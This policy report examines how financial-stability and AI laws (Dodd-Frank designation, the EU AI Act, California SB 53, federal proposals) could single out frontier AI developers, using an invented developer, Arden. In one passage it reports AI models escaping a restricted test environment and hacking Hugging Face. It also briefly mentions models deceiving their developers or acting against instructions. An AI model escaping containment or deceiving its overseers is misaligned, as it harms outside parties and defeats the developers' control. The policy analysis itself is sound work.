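AI companies can harm the financial system as borrowers, as investments and as suppliers. If Arden defaulted on $80 billion of debt, banks, insurers and private credit funds would lose money. If investors lost faith in AI, people who bought shares with borrowed money would have to sell. If Arden's models went offline, banks that use them to detect fraud might have to delay payments. The Council already looks for these kinds of harm when it studies insurers. By August 2026, the Financial Stability Board, FINRA (the US brokerage industry's self-regulator) and Canada's banking regulator had each flagged AI as a threat to financial stability, according to Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned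 that AI poses systemic risk to markets*. They cited high valuations, borrowing by individual investors and cyber weaknesses.

Harm from what a model can do is a separate problem. A model might act against its developer's instructions or help someone make a biological weapon, even if the developer has no debt and no outages. Higher capital requirements would make Arden less likely to default, but they would not change what its models will do for a user.

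The Council can consider dangers that start outside finance, but only for their effect on the financial system. It could study whether a pandemic would cause a market crash, for example, but it has no authority to decide whether an AI model makes a pandemic more likely.

The two risks overlap most in cybersecurity. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, warned finance ministers and central bank governors in August 2026 that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). He asked financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for disruption at many firms at once. The Council can urge regulators to make banks fix their software faster and practise for an attack. It cannot order a developer to test a model's hacking ability or delay the model's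 release. Those orders would require a law aimed at model capabilities.

### Designating payment activities

Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act is the Council's most direct way to reach a technology company, because it has no 85 percent test. It lets the Council designate payment, clearing or settlement activities, as well as shared systems like those it designated in 2012. An activity qualifies only if its failure or disruption could spread serious liquidity or credit problems and threaten financial stability.

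Cravath's *Potential FSOC Scrutiny of “Big Tech” Firms* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the power covers activities that "financial institutions" carry out to help complete financial transactions. A "financial institution" includes any company engaged in activities that are financial or incidental to a financial activity. A developer that moved customers' money could therefore qualify even if payments made up only 1 percent of its revenue.

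Rohit Chopra, then the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, raised this possibility in December 2023. He said large technology firms were entering finance through payment networks, cloud computing and the foundation models behind new uses of AI. He added that the Council was "actively evaluating" its first use of Title VIII for payment activities, but named no company. Two months later, Cravath noted that the Council had never used that power or published rules for it. Chopra has since left the Council.

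To use this authority, the Council would have to consult the relevant regulators, publish a notice and offer affected companies a hearing. The required vote is the same as under section 113. The Federal Reserve, or in some cases the SEC or the CFTC, would then set standards for everyone who carries out the activity, though it could exempt smaller firms. The standards could cover capital, collateral and risk management. This activities-based approach would be binding, unlike recommendations under section 120.

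Suppose Arden's AI agents shop for customers and pay with their bank cards. The banks and the card network complete the payment, and Arden only sends the instruction. The Council might argue that Arden helps complete the transaction, because the statutory examples include communicating details of unsettled transactions, and the Council may add "similar functions". Its case would be much weaker if Arden only rented a model to a payment company. Title VIII fits payments far better than cloud computing or foundation models, though Chopra mentioned all three together. A designation would cover only Arden's payment activity.

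### Reaching a developer through its customers and lenders

Federal banking regulators can already examine companies that perform certain services for banks, under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. They can examine the service as if the bank performed it, without a vote of the Council. Examiners could use this power to check how Arden protects a bank's data and recovers from an outage, but not to review the rest of its business. Arden might dispute whether a general-purpose assistant is a covered service, because Congress wrote the law with work such as bookkeeping in mind.

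Other regulators have less power. FSOC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) asks Congress to let the Federal Housing Finance Agency examine the suppliers of the companies it regulates, which include Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The report also warns that small banks have little bargaining power over suppliers and few resources to check them.

Many banks do not deal directly with the developer. A bank might buy customer-service software from a vendor that uses Arden's model on another company's cloud. Firms at a Treasury roundtable in April 2026 complained that vendors may adopt AI tools without telling them, and that the firms have little control over their suppliers' suppliers (U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026)). An examiner who starts with a bank's contracts might therefore miss a developer on which hundreds of banks depend.

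The Council could also use section 120 to recommend standards for financial companies. It might ask banking regulators to limit each bank's total lending to AI developers, or to require a backup for any model that a bank needs to make payments. If the regulators agreed, Arden might pay more to borrow or have to offer banks better terms. But the regulators could refuse, and the recommendation would give nobody authority over Arden itself. Section 120 is the best available tool for dealing with AI companies' debts, because it is the lenders' losses that would threaten the financial system.

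### European and British powers over critical suppliers

The European Union and Britain can designate a technology supplier as critical to finance without showing that it is a financial company. The EU's power comes from its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. European supervisors consider how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its financial customers are, how much those customers rely on it for critical work, and how easily they could switch suppliers.

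The supervisors' first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP and Bloomberg. No company whose main business is AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, was on it. But Google develops its own models, and Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models through their clouds, so the list covers some important routes by which AI reaches banks.

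Supervisors can demand information from a designated supplier, inspect it and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses to cooperate with their enquiries, they can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. They cannot fine it just for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can tell financial firms to stop using the service, but this is hard to do if the supplier really is critical.

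In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Financial regulators can then make binding rules for those services. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury had still designated no suppliers a year later, when a parliamentary committee criticised the delay.

Both powers avoid some of the difficulties the Council had with MetLife. A supervisor can count how many banks use a supplier and test how long they would take to switch, which is easier than predicting a run by policyholders. But these powers deal with outages and other operational failures, so they would do little about a developer's debts and nothing about most dangerous capabilities.

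### What the Council is doing about AI

The Council made AI one of four priorities in its December 2025 annual report, alongside the Treasury market, cyber risk and bank regulation. It also set up an AI working group, which Treasury official Christina Skinner described to the members that month (FSOC (2025)).

The group looks for ways AI could strengthen the financial system, including uses by regulators, and for rules that discourage adoption. It also monitors risks from AI inside and outside finance. The annual report gives much more space to AI's uses in lending, trading, insurance and supervision than to the main risks, which get one paragraph. In that paragraph, the Council tells financial institutions to manage their exposures to AI-related companies, because the companies' valuations depend on strong future earnings. In its AI recommendations, the Council does not ask any regulator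 to impose a new requirement.

The Council and the Treasury held four roundtables with financial firms, technology companies and regulators between March and May 2026. The roundtables covered strategy and governance, efficiency, cybersecurity, and financial stability. At the last one, according to the Treasury, participants asked for rules on AI that were no stricter than those for people doing the same work. Some wanted supervisors to treat a firm's effective use of AI as reducing its risk.

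Comptroller Jonathan Gould told the same meeting that recently revised guidance on how banks should check the models they rely on was not intended to apply to generative and agentic AI, the kinds of AI that frontier developers are best known for. Banks still have general duties to manage their risks and suppliers, but they have less specific advice on how to do so for these systems.

When Treasury's AI innovation series ended, Skinner argued that outdated rules can make firms reluctant to innovate, which can itself threaten financial stability (U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026)). She has a point about cyber defence, where a bank with old tools may be easier to attack. But her argument leaves out what happens if many banks adopt the same model and it fails.

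The Council has also paid some attention to AI companies' finances. In March 2026, staff briefed the members on the implications of rising AI investment (U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on March 25, 2026* (2026)). So far the Council has only monitored and discussed the subject, and it has announced no plan to designate an AI company or its payment activities.

### What two Senate bills would add

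Two bills introduced in 2026 would give the Council more work on AI. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, both Democrats, introduced the AI Bubble Transparency Act (S. 4743) in June. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act (S. 5358) in August. The table relies on the U.S. Senate's *AI Bubble Transparency Act* for the first bill and on an unofficial summary, *FAIRR Act*, for the second.

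| | S. 4743 | S. 5358 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Financial companies' loans to AI companies and investments in them | The use of AI in finance |
| Information | Compulsory reports from financial companies | A study of how firms use AI |
| Council report | Within a year | Within 180 days |
| New rules | None, but the Council must make recommendations | SEC rules on how market participants govern AI |
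| Suppliers | No new powers | Wider powers to oversee suppliers to housing finance companies and credit unions |
| Power to designate AI developers | No | None listed |

Under S. 4743, the Office of Financial Research would have 180 days to order financial companies to report their exposures to chip makers, data centres, cloud providers and model developers. It could exempt banks with less than $10 billion in assets and companies with less than $500 million of exposure. The reports would include each loan's size, interest rate, term and collateral. The Council would publish its findings and recommend action under section 120, and Congress would receive the unredacted data.

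The office can already compel data from financial companies, so the bill would mainly require it to use a power it already has. In January, Warren and colleagues asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to open an inquiry into AI debt, and the Treasury did not confirm that it would (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026)). The data would help the Council, which cannot judge how a default would spread without knowing who holds the debt. But the order would go to lenders and investors, not to AI companies. Lenders would have to report borrowers' off-balance-sheet debts, which they may not fully know. If the office used all 180 days, the Council would have only about six months to collect the data, analyse it and publish a report.

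S. 5358 would do more about banks' and brokers' use of AI. It revives the same senators' *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (U.S. Senate, 2023). That bill would have had the Council identify gaps in regulation and then start the section 120 process to fill them, so its recommendations would still not have been binding. It would also have barred developers from using contracts to escape civil liability if a defect in a model's design led to a violation of securities law. The summary of the 2026 bill does not list that provision.

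S. 5358 would probably affect a frontier developer most directly through the new powers over suppliers. If Arden worked for Fannie Mae, the Federal Housing Finance Agency could examine that work as if Fannie Mae had done it itself. The Council's annual report asks for much the same power, so this part of the bill has support from both parties and from the current regulators.

### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

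In 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview with the Wall Street Journal that the government might provide a "federal backstop" for the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon backed away from the idea, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI benefits more from seeming too important to fail than it would from an actual rescue, because investors and business partners are easier to persuade if they expect the government to help, and politicians hesitate to withdraw their support.

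Leicht doubts that a rescue was ever likely. OpenAI employs few people compared with the carmakers the government rescued in 2008 and 2009, AI is unpopular with voters, and other companies could buy and use its data centres. Even then, lenders could lose heavily if the buyers paid much less than the data centres cost.

The dispute shows that people were discussing a rescue, but not how strongly investors expected one. Measuring that would take price evidence like that used in the event studies of insurers. Sacks's denial may have lowered expectations, but a government can reverse its position in a crisis, as it did in 2008 when it let Lehman Brothers fail and then rescued AIG.

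One of the Council's statutory purposes is to end expectations of government rescue, but the wording quoted in its annual report applies to large bank holding companies and nonbank financial companies. The Council could tell banks not to count on a bailout when they lend to OpenAI. The Act does not give it the same task for investors in OpenAI itself.

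## How AI laws single out developers and models

The Council votes on companies one at a time. Most AI laws instead set a threshold, such as an amount of computation used to train a model, and cover every developer above it. The European Union uses both methods. Its threshold automatically places the largest models under extra rules, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add others by decision.

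### The EU's models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those "with systemic risk". The duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the model and offers it in Europe. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

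In the AI Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale harm from the most capable models, including harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. This differs from the financial sense of the term, and nobody has to show that one company's failure would bring down another. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act has turned systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. The compute threshold offsets some of that uncertainty, because a developer can work out in advance whether a model will exceed it.

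Suppose Arden, the invented AI developer, plans a model with 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of training data. A common rule of thumb multiplies these two figures together and then by six, which gives 1.8 × 10^25 operations and puts Arden over the threshold before it has trained anything.

The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Providers should estimate their compute before the main training run starts, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), reproduced by PPC Land (2025). The Commission can therefore learn about a model months before anyone can use it. The Council, by contrast, had to search for its candidates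 in public data and regulators' files.

### Contesting the label

Arden can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks. It must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If the Commission intends to reject them, it must send Arden a draft decision, hear its response, give it access to its file and explain the result. MetLife, by contrast, had to go to court to see parts of its file. But Arden's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments, whereas a company under Council review has no new duties until the final vote.

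Arden cannot avoid the label by promising safeguards. Under the guidelines, safeguards count towards compliance, not exclusion, because a model with strong safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control. Under the Council's 2026 proposal, by contrast, a company that fixed the problem during the off-ramp could avoid designation altogether. The European rule is better suited to a model whose safeguards might fail or whose developer might later remove them, but it gives developers no chance to avoid the label by making a model safer.

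If the Commission accepts Arden's arguments, the extra duties end once it notifies Arden of its decision. Arden must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. This addresses a gap in the Council's process, since the Council released GE Capital without any lasting conditions.

The standard also changes over time, because the Commission does not treat "the most advanced models" as a fixed level of ability. A model that would have counted as advanced in 2024 might not count in 2026. The Act requires the Commission to update the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25. The EU's research arm published studies in October 2025 on the threshold and on a model's reach as a sign of systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes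 studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

### Designation by the Commission

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria, listed in an annex to the AI Act, include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. Like the factors in section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, these criteria have no fixed weights. Autonomy matters more as developers sell agents that act for their users, but the Commission has described its thinking on how to regulate agents as preliminary.

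The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. If a provider failed to report a model that crossed the compute threshold, the Commission can designate that model too. The duties then date back to when the model met the condition, and the provider may have to pay a fine.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, and again six months after any refusal, but must offer "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Council reviews each designation annually whether or not the company asks, and it released Prudential through that process largely because it had changed its mind about the original evidence. Under the EU rules, a provider arguing only that the Commission had been wrong from the start would have to go to the EU's courts instead of requesting a reassessment.

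Article 52 gives this right to reassessment only to providers whose models the Commission designated on the annex's criteria. A model classified because it met the compute threshold can avoid or lose that status mainly if its provider argues successfully against it at notification or if the threshold changes. This restriction matters less than it would for an insurer, because developers replace their models often. Arden's status will depend on its newest models.

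### How the Commission has used its powers

Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that it could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

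The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 providers received them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reported in December that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that most recipients had not been in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request, but said it was in close contact with both.

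The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Giving a misleading answer to a request is one ground for a fine. The Commission can also test a model itself, order the provider to reduce a risk, or restrict or recall the model in Europe. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalls. Before issuing an order, the Commission would normally hold a structured dialogue in which the provider could offer commitments, and the Commission could make those binding.

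These powers go further than the Council's own, but the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Council's staff is about as small, but the Federal Reserve supervises the companies the Council designates, while the AI Office has to do the supervision itself.

The European Commission has also designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, whose threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. Uuk explains that this law deals with how the service affects its users, elections and minors, not with how OpenAI trains the underlying model. A developer can therefore fall under one European regime because of its model's capabilities and another because of its product's popularity.

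### Compute and revenue in state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, classifies developers. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

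Arden determines for itself whether it meets the thresholds. If the state's attorney general disagrees and sues for a penalty, a court decides. Arden gets no hearing beforehand because no official makes a decision it could contest. A developer can stop being "large" if its revenue falls below $500 million, but it remains a frontier developer because it cannot undo a training run. The state's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

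The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Illinois's SB 315 also uses compute and revenue thresholds.

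The revenue threshold protects small companies from paperwork, but revenue is a weak sign of danger. A well-funded company can spend billions of dollars on training before it has anything to sell. California would still require such a company to report incidents, but not to publish a plan for preventing them.

### The argument for covering companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should single out large developers instead of models or uses. Ball later joined the White House's science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their main test is annual spending, and their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one.

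They object to compute thresholds mainly because training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, about two weeks before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a 10^26 threshold, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Giving such models more time to reason after training improves their performance. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A developer can also run dozens of small models together as one system, which a per-model threshold does not take into account.

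Compute is also becoming harder to count. If Arden uses one model to write training data for another, someone has to decide whether that work counts. The same question arises for failed training runs and for models that continue to learn from their users. A covered model might also design a more efficient successor that needs too little compute to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer each of these questions, but they expect the answers to be complicated and to go out of date quickly. States might also answer them differently.

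A law could cover any model with a dangerous ability, such as skill at deceiving its developer, instead of using compute to decide which models to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. The objection is serious because governments still learn much of what they know about these dangers from developers' own tests.

They also argue that not all risks are tied to a single model. A spy might steal an algorithm that lets a rival build its own powerful system. An employee might sabotage a company's safety tests. Or a developer might let a capable agent work with a weaker model that knows dangerous biology, creating a risk that neither model poses alone. They compare this with finance, where a failure elsewhere in a bank can make a sound product dangerous overnight. They contrast it with medicines, which rarely change once shipped.

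An incident in July 2026 supports the case for laws that cover developers as companies. OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Uuk, it was unclear how the EU's law could be enforced in this case because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. A law that covered OpenAI as a company could apply to its testing whether or not it released those models.

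Ball and Ramakrishnan also think a company-based law would simplify disclosure. Arden could report every few months on any dangerous abilities it had found, without anyone having to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. The European guidelines partly solve that problem by treating everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

### The case for covering models

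Supporters of model-based rules can answer that the harm usually comes from the model. If a small company trains a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the company's low spending does not make the model safer. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would miss such companies if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the largest developers. They have no good answer to this, though they think the leading companies would still need special rules.

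If Arden publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, other companies can run and change the model without Arden. European law extends some duties to these companies. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result if it significantly changes the model's abilities or risks. The usual sign of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A law based only on each company's spending would miss a company that made a dangerous change cheaply, and the compute test might miss it too.

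Spending can also be hard to measure. Arden might use the same chips to serve customers during the day and train models at night, and its accountants would have to divide the cost. A company could also split its research among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in other fields, and that evasion would be obvious because so few developers are this large. This answers the concern about subsidiaries better than the problem of dividing the cost of shared chips.

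The table applies three tests to four invented developers, all of which offer their models in Europe.

| Developer | Largest training run | Annual revenue | Annual AI research spending | EU presumption | "Large" in California | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 3 × 10^26 | $40 billion | $12 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Birch, a new laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | $1.5 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
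| Cedar, a specialist | 2 × 10^25 | $100 million | $200 million | Yes | No | No |
| Dogwood, which builds small reasoning models | 8 × 10^24 | $5 billion | $2 billion | No | No | Yes |

The tests give the same result for Arden, which is the easy case. Dogwood could be the most worrying omission if its small models turn out to be very capable. The Commission could still designate those models individually, but California has no comparable power.

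Combining the tests is a reasonable compromise. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves suggest that a law could use a model to decide which company is covered and then regulate the company's wider conduct. California did roughly this two months later, although it added a test based on revenue instead of research spending. A research spending test would have been better at catching companies like Birch.

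### Federal proposals in 2026

The federal proposals of 2026 included developers' own policy blueprints, a draft bill called the Great American AI Act, and a self-regulatory body modelled on the securities industry's. Any of these would have to settle who is covered and who decides. If a federal law overrode state laws, its test for coverage would be the only one in the United States.

In the securities industry, Congress decided which firms are covered. A firm that trades securities for the public must generally register with the SEC and join FINRA, which writes and enforces detailed rules under the SEC's supervision. The firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. It remains covered until it stops doing this business.

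An AI version would still need a law to define which developers had to join, which could be based on compute, spending or both. The arrangement could put people who understand the technology in charge of the details. But a brokerage regulator oversees thousands of firms, while Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. With so few members, one or two large developers could dominate the body meant to supervise them.

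### A tier borrowed from bank regulation

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a power much closer to the Council's. It would create a category of "Systemically Important AI Institution" for laboratories whose failure or compromise would have serious consequences across the AI industry. Designation would depend on a laboratory's capabilities, its concentration of computing power, and how many other systems rely on its models.

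The idea comes from the international rules for the largest banks, which must hold more capital than smaller ones. Regulators identify these banks mainly by a score calculated from published measures. Mehta's three criteria are less exact and would leave more to judgment, as the Council's factors do.

Mehta would require more testing, independent audits and tighter controls for systems with a high "Effective Compute-at-Risk". This measure multiplies a model's training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach. If Arden has a model trained with 10^26 operations, an autonomy score of 0.5 and a reach score of 0.4, the result is 2 × 10^25. If Arden then connects the model to twice as many systems and the reach score rises to 0.8, the result doubles, even though the model is the same. The measure therefore reflects how a model is deployed, which training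 compute alone does not, but the result depends on who assigns the scores. Mehta expects laboratories to try to lower their scores, as banks have done with their own risk models, and proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits.

A government coordinator would run the system, at first as a voluntary pilot. Mehta suggests giving this role to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, but acknowledges that neither can currently compel laboratories to report incidents. A laboratory could ask a court to review its designation. The system would expire unless legislators renewed it. Expiry would release every laboratory at once, but would not give an individual laboratory a way to leave if it no longer belonged in the group.

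Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks fails in some respects. Nobody can audit a model's abilities the way they can audit a balance sheet, and no market continually reprices an AI laboratory's risk. A central bank can lend to a bank in trouble, but there is no equivalent remedy for a dangerous AI system that has already spread. Mehta also cites the Council's changes to its guidance in 2023 and 2026 as evidence that even established designation systems follow political cycles.

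A coordinator might also use its power to punish laboratories that had fallen out of political favour. To guard against this, Mehta proposes court review and strict limits on the use of reported data. In 2026 Anthropic took a dispute over this kind of power to court.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. Such a designation is meant to protect the government as a customer by keeping suppliers it considers unsafe out of defence work. It is not a finding that the supplier's models endanger the public, and it does not put the supplier under a safety regulator.

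The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon judged Anthropic individually, without applying a compute or revenue threshold, and Anthropic contested the judgment in court.

Courts reached different results on two designations of Anthropic made under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

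That reasoning could apply to many developers besides Anthropic, because any developer that updates or controls a model after delivery has some influence over it. The California ruling shows that a company can also challenge the government's motive, which was not the basis for the decision in MetLife's case. If a court finds that a designation was punishment for speech, a better explanation would not save it, though one might have saved MetLife's designation.

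On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

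## What the record suggests for designating AI developers

At least two writers on AI governance briefly draw lessons from the Council's history. Mehta treats its reversals as a warning about political cycles, and Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, says that interagency committees like the Council have proved cumbersome. Inferences not attributed to an author are new to this report, and nobody else has tested them.

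### A number or a judgment

The Council judged companies one at a time, which caused two problems. MetLife sued and won because the Council had explained its judgment badly. Nothing obliged the Council to keep using its power to designate companies, so it has designated none since 2014. With a numerical threshold, Arden, the invented developer, would have much less to dispute, and its duties would begin whether or not an official acted.

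Numerical thresholds can become outdated. In 2010 Congress imposed stricter rules on banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion because the old one covered too many banks. A compute threshold can also end up covering too few models if developers learn to build dangerous ones with less compute.

Thomas would combine the two methods. Any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations would have to join a self-regulatory body, and the government could add newcomers that had clearly arranged their business to escape the rules. A government agency would update the threshold, because established developers would be tempted to set it to their own advantage.

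The discretionary half of such a scheme could still lapse. Mehta borrows a partial remedy from bank regulation, where supervisors watch how far lending has outgrown the economy. They must respond publicly when the reading is high, though they do not have to raise capital requirements. The Council had no duty to respond publicly when a company crossed the six thresholds it set in 2012.

An AI regulator could therefore be required to publish its reasons whenever a developer crossed the threshold and the regulator decided not to designate it. The best objection is that the reasons would soon become boilerplate, and that investors and customers might read them as a certificate of safety. Those are smaller problems than letting the designation power fall into disuse without explanation.

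### What the regulator has to show

The judge in MetLife's case wanted the Council to connect its evidence to the harm it predicted. The Council's 2026 proposal would add estimates of likelihood and net benefit, which nobody can make well for an unprecedented harm. American Banker's *Don’t put SIFI designations on the back burner*, an opinion article about the Treasury's 2017 recommendations, argued that a council acts too late if it waits until a company's distress is likely.

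Removing the burden altogether is also dangerous. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Thomas reports that both restrictions ended after informal negotiations and calls the approach ad hoc. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the AI policy group ARI, describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme and calls for a fair, clearly defined procedure for restricting a model.

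The regulator's burden of proof could instead increase with the severity of the requirement it imposes. A developer above a threshold would have to report its tests and admit outside examiners, and the regulator would not have to prove anything else. To delay or withdraw a particular model, the regulator would need evidence of what that model can do and a plausible account of how harm would follow. A benchmark score alone would not be enough, just as a list of MetLife's debts was not, because neither shows how harm would follow.

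Ball and Ramakrishnan support the lighter half of this, arguing that a law meant to help the public understand AI risks should apply even before anyone has established those risks. Dangerous properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

The strongest objection to the reporting system is that a future government could use it against developers it disliked. Mehta's limits on the use of the data would help, but such a government might ignore them. That is a good reason to collect less data, for example by requiring test results and security arrangements but not model weights or user data, as Mehta also proposes.

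### Rules before the label

The Federal Reserve set GE Capital's standards two years after the company's designation, and it never finished the rules for insurers. The 2026 proposal in the Federal Register would not fix this delay, because the Federal Reserve would still tailor a company's standards after the vote to designate it.

AI proposals risk the same fault. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's federal blueprint by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that OpenAI had described the override of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors. If Congress enacted such a plan as written, states would lose their rules before the federal rules worked.

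A legislature could avoid this by requiring default rules that apply from the day of designation, which the regulator could then adjust for each developer. Rules written in advance can fit badly, as bank rules did for insurers, but this is less of a risk with AI developers because the few companies at the frontier do similar work.

But the defaults would have to be modest. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. They would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for a single model goes out of date when the model changes. Early rules could require Arden to test for hacking ability and report the results, even before anyone knew what score should stop a release.

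### Seventeen months

The Council took 17 months to review MetLife, from July 2013 to December 2014. Frontier AI models change much more in that time than an insurer does.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double 4.7 times in seventeen months, growing about 26-fold. The table applies the same arithmetic to other delays.

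| Step | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU deadline for reporting a model | 2 weeks | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| Notice before a vote on an in-depth review (2026 proposal) | 60 days | 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| Off-ramp (2026 proposal) | 180 days | 1.6 | 3 times |
| California's review of its definitions | 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| MetLife, from notice to final vote | 17 months | 4.7 | 26 times |
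| GE Capital, from designation to standards | 24 months | 6.7 | 100 times |

If Arden's best model could do one-hour tasks when a review like MetLife's began, its successors could do 26-hour tasks by the time of the vote. METR's measurements rose by a similar amount over 20 months, from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, although METR had added harder tasks.

The trend is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. A 10 percent change in either direction would put growth over 17 months between 20-fold and 38-fold. The time horizons were less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3.

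A 26-fold increase in task length does not make a model 26 times as capable or as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that succeeds half the time is also too unreliable for much unsupervised work. And a short task, such as explaining a step in making a weapon, may be more dangerous than a long one.

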